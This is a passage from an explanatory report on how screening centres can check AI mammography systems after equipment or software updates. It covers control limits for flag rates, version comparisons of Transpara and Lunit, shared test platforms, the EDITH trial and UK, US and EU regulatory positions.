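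If a study split its data into the 36 combinations in the UK survey and tested each separately at the 5% level, it would produce about two false alarms on average even if nothing was wrong. Many of the groups would also contain only a few cancers. Confidence intervals help readers judge the results for these small groups, and an estimate of the spread between sites, like the range calculated for Norway, shows how much of the variation is more than chance.

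Setting a separate threshold for each site before the test can also hide differences in scores, as it may have done with Google's system. The meta-analysis proposes a trial across several regions in which a single fixed version of one AI system uses the same centrally chosen threshold everywhere. This would make differences in scores easy to see, but it would also affect women's care, and at a site like Aberdeen the threshold could send far too many women to arbitration or recall. Researchers can get the same information from stored images or a silent run by reporting the share of women flagged first at the common threshold and then at each site's own.

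## Checks at installation and after equipment changes

After a programme chooses an AI system, each centre still has to find out how that system scores images from its own machines. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for introducing AI in radiology, starts with offline tests on the institution's own data, followed by a limited trial, then full use with continued monitoring. The failures in Aberdeen, London and Switzerland suggest what such tests should check for in breast screening.

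### A local check, step by step

The centre first lists every mammography machine with its model, software version and processing settings, along with the version of the AI system. Most of this information is in the image headers. The centre uses the list to group the results. Aberdeen had five machines of one model but needed two groups because the software versions differed.

The next step is a silent run like the one in London. Stored images are enough for a first check if they come from the current software. Live images also test whether the centre's network delivers them. In GEMINI, an IT fault kept many images from reaching Mia. About 300 examinations, roughly a month's output from one Aberdeen machine, are enough to reveal a large shift in the share of women flagged.

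The centre then compares its machines. For each one it needs the share of women flagged, the spread of the scores and the number of examinations that the AI system rejected. It should set these beside the human recall rate and the ages of the women, in case the women differ rather than the images. Some variation is due to chance. If the AI system should flag a share *p* of women, and a machine has supplied *n* examinations, about 99.7% of results should fall within

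*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 10% and *n* = 300, the limits are 4.8% and 15.2%. Mia's monthly rate on the upgraded Aberdeen machines never fell below 23.8%, so one month of results would have been enough to detect the rise. A fall is harder to detect. If the true rate dropped to 5%, the monthly result would still be within the limits about half the time.

Replacing the 3 with a 2 would catch that fall nearly 90% of the time. But a centre that checked five machines every month would have about three false alarms a year, compared with one every six years with the wider limits. A sensible compromise might be to investigate when a result crosses the narrower limits and stop using the AI when it crosses the wider ones.

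If the machines differ, the centre and the supplier can set a separate threshold for each group of machines. They should choose each threshold using one set of women and test it on another, keeping all of a woman's examinations in the same set. The share of women flagged can look normal even when the AI system misses cancers, so the centre should also run the system on mammograms of recent cancers from each machine. There will be too few cancers to estimate sensitivity precisely, but missing more than a third of them, as ProFound did on Philips machines with the common threshold, would be a clear warning.

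Before the AI affects anyone's care, the centre should also decide what would make it switch the system off. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, guidance for US imaging practices, recommends deciding who has the authority to do this and preparing staff to work without the AI. Preparing staff may be harder. If AI has replaced the second reader at a centre that screens 20,000 women a year, switching it off means finding people to do nearly 400 extra readings a week. A centre that no longer has those readers may be reluctant to switch the AI off, even when its own criteria for doing so are met.

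### Repeating the check after an update

A centre can test an AI update before using it by running the old and new versions on the same stored images, so that any difference in the scores comes from the AI. An update to the mammography machine is harder to test in advance, because the new images do not exist until after the change.

A centre can upgrade one machine first and withhold its AI results until staff have checked them. Aberdeen's upgrades happened to be staggered, which made the cause of the jumps clear. A physicist can also X-ray the same test object before and after the upgrade. This could reveal a change in processing, but not how much that change would shift the scores of real examinations. The GEMINI team avoided the problem by pausing all machine changes, but a centre can hardly do that for years.

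### When the AI itself changes

Updates to the AI can change scores even if the images stay the same. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018, all taken with one model of mammography machine, the Siemens Inspiration. The table shows how many examinations received the top score of 10.

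| Examinations with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 (10.1%) | 12,605 (10.7%) |
| 737 screen-detected cancers | 642 (87.1%) | 689 (93.5%) |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 (45.0%) | 89 (44.5%) |
| 3,071 recalls of women without cancer | 774 (25.2%) | 963 (31.4%) |

The newer version performed better overall, with an AUC of 0.928 compared with 0.908 for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. If a programme gave extra attention to every examination scoring 10, using the newer version would have increased the number of these examinations by about 5% and the number of screen-detected cancers among them by 47.

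The improvement was limited to cancers the radiologists had found. Version 2.1 also gave its top score to more of the healthy women the radiologists had recalled. The update may have brought the scores closer to the radiologists' opinions. If so, the gain in screen-detected cancers would overstate what the new version adds as a second reader.

Individual women's scores also changed in ways the totals don't show. The number of interval cancers scoring 10 fell by only one, because 23 rose to that score and 24 fell below it. Among the screen-detected cancers, 58 rose to a 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had independently rated the breast as at least moderately suspicious. A centre that compared only the share of women flagged by each version would have seen almost no change.

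Every image came from the same machine model, so the study cannot show whether the update had the same effect on other machines. According to ScreenPoint, the training data for version 2.1 included more manufacturers and centres. The update may therefore also have changed how the AI's results differ between machines, and a centre could not rely on a comparison of machines made with the old version.

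After a smaller update, a centre has to decide whether to accept the vendor's word that the algorithm is unchanged. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a German study at six sites, used Transpara 1.7.3 without recalibrating it. ScreenPoint had said that the algorithm was the same as in version 1.7.0. That may well be true, and a centre could check it with little effort by running a few hundred stored examinations through both versions. The scores should match if the algorithm and the image preparation are unchanged.

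### Shared test sets and platforms

The UK's PERFORMS scheme already tests mammogram readers on the same sets of difficult examinations with known outcomes. Researchers used ten of these sets, with 600 cases in total, to compare two successive versions of Lunit INSIGHT MMG. The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, a difference that chance could explain. Specificity was 87.4% and 88.2% respectively, compared with an average of 79.0% for the human readers.

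Such a test takes far less time than waiting for new cancers. Because the images stay fixed, it suits AI updates but cannot detect a problem with a centre's new mammography machine. The sets also contain many more cancers than ordinary screening, and human readers may recall more women in a test than they would in the clinic, which would make the AI look better by comparison.

Cossío and colleagues designed VAI-B, the Swedish platform that supplied the data for the study of mismatched thresholds, as a permanent service. Suppliers can submit new versions of their products, and hospitals can add their own images to see how each product performs on them. Each AI system took 10 to 15 seconds to process an examination, so processing 1,000 examinations one at a time would take each system about three or four hours.

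Getting the data in place is the slower work. In the 2023 design, a hospital had to install software that removes the women's identities and sends the images to a cloud server in Germany. Someone also had to link the examinations to cancer records, and engineers installed each AI system by hand. The pilot's image collection ended in 2021, so it cannot represent machines or software installed since then unless centres add new images.

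The European project MAIBAI aims to develop the validation protocols that such tests need. EURAMET's *Developing a metrological framework for assessment of image-based Artificial Intelligence systems* calls the lack of standard guidelines for evaluating medical AI an obstacle to its use. The partners include the Dutch reference centre for screening and the Royal Surrey hospital trust in England. The project is due to run from 2023 to 2026, and EURAMET lists it as in progress.

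### Official positions in the UK

England published *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021) but later withdrew it in favour of a review and position statement from the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on changes to screening. The committee's *UK NSC sponsors new research into use of AI in breast screening* (2023) explains that the 2021 review did not find enough evidence to introduce AI. The committee expected new research to change that position and promised to update it when the evidence changed. The position addresses whether the programme should adopt AI but does not give centres a procedure for testing each machine or software version.

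Much of the new evidence should come from the EDITH trial. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reported on 23 November that recruitment had begun in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 women are to be invited.

The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000. Each centre will use one AI product, chosen at random. The researchers will randomise clinic days to ordinary double reading, AI in place of the second reader, or AI that sorts examinations before people read them. At each centre, all three groups will use the same machines, so the days with ordinary double reading will provide a continuous comparison for that centre's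 AI results.

The main analysis could still miss a problem at one centre. The trial will accept up to 2 extra recalls per 1,000 women. If there were 30 centres of equal size and only one had a fault, that centre could recall 60 extra women per 1,000 before the average passed the limit. Human arbitration makes such a large rise unlikely, but the team would still need to monitor each centre separately.

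The EDITH researchers plan to measure accuracy by AI product and by mammography system. Towards the end of the trial, they will run the participating products on its stored mammograms to find out which works best with each manufacturer's machines. The main trial could not answer this well because each of its about 30 centres would use only one product, so many pairings of product and machine would be untested or tested at only one or two centres. The trial's registry entry lists no separate results by software version. Enrolment is due to continue until November 2028, so many machines may have new software by the time the comparison is ready.

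The trial also aims to develop a method for monitoring AI after a national rollout. Its main analysis will include women whose images the AI cannot read, whom the Swiss study left out of its main analysis, so the results should be closer to what a whole programme could expect.

### Official positions in the US and the EU

The American College of Radiology comes closest to recommending the check described above. It advises practices to test AI on local images from a variety of manufacturers, models and protocols, and to agree beforehand what counts as acceptable performance. It also advises them to keep a list of AI versions and monitor for drift, a gradual loss of performance. Medical physicists can help assess the effect of changes to protocols or hardware. The guidance does not specifically recommend retesting the AI after a software update on the imaging machine, like the one in Aberdeen.

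None of this is compulsory. The college approved the guidance in May 2026 and states that it does not set a legal standard of care. According to the American College of Radiology's *First practice parameter for imaging AI*, practices can earn a voluntary quality label, ARCH-AI. AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI helping hospital administrators advance responsible AI in medical imaging* explains that they do so by attesting that the right controls are in place. AuntMinnie's *SIIM* reports that a formal accreditation programme could be approved in spring 2027.

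The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, to monitor AI in routine use. It compares the AI's output with the radiologist's report and collects some details from the image header. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, argues that such monitoring can reveal a change in performance but cannot show whether the images caused it. In tests on lung CT scans, processing the same scan to produce a sharper image changed the AI's measurements enough to move 8 of 155 nodules into another size category. Some differently processed scans also had identical header labels, although simple pixel measurements could distinguish them.

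In Aberdeen, the software version in the header did reveal the cause, so Soliman's objection is probably too strong for mammography, as long as the registry collects that entry. A more basic limit is that the registry compares the AI's result with a radiologist's report rather than a diagnosis, so it would count a cancer that both missed as agreement.

US device law mainly covers changes to the AI product. The FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan, in which a supplier sets out future changes and how it will test them. The supplier can then make those changes without applying again. The plan does not require a hospital to retest the AI when its mammography machine gets new software.

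In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires organisations that use high-risk AI to monitor it in line with the supplier's instructions. Neither law prescribes a separate test for each mammography machine or software version. A supplier could include such a test in its instructions, which would give centres a much stronger reason to do it.

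### Who should do the work

The American College of Radiology holds practices and their clinicians ultimately responsible for care that involves AI. It expects suppliers to warn customers before releasing a new version and encourages them to report changes in performance for particular patient groups. Cossío and colleagues doubt that hospitals can manage the testing alone, because most lack the computing infrastructure. The Aberdeen team wanted a national framework with shared data.

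Suppliers have a commercial interest in a good result and may not know that a centre has upgraded its mammography machines, though leaving the checks to them would be simplest for centres. In Aberdeen, university researchers addressed the conflict of interest by testing Kheiron's thresholds independently. Keeping track of equipment changes requires the centre's help, because its staff know when an engineer has visited.

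Regular testing would be most expensive for small centres. A check needs roughly the same number of examinations per machine however busy the machine is, and on VAI-B the cost rises in proportion to that number. If each update required 500 examinations, that would be about 13% of a year's screening on a typical Aberdeen machine, but half on one that sees 1,000 women a year. The centre with the quieter machine would have to either go without AI on it for the six months needed to collect the examinations, or accept a less certain result.

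The college allows regional groups or suppliers to take on some of the roles. A national body could go further by testing each AI version once on every common combination of machine and software, using cancer cases from many centres. A small centre would then need only enough local examinations to confirm that its scores matched the national results for its combination. Centres with unusual settings, like the one in the UK survey that seemed to have its own version of Siemens processing, would still need their own full check.
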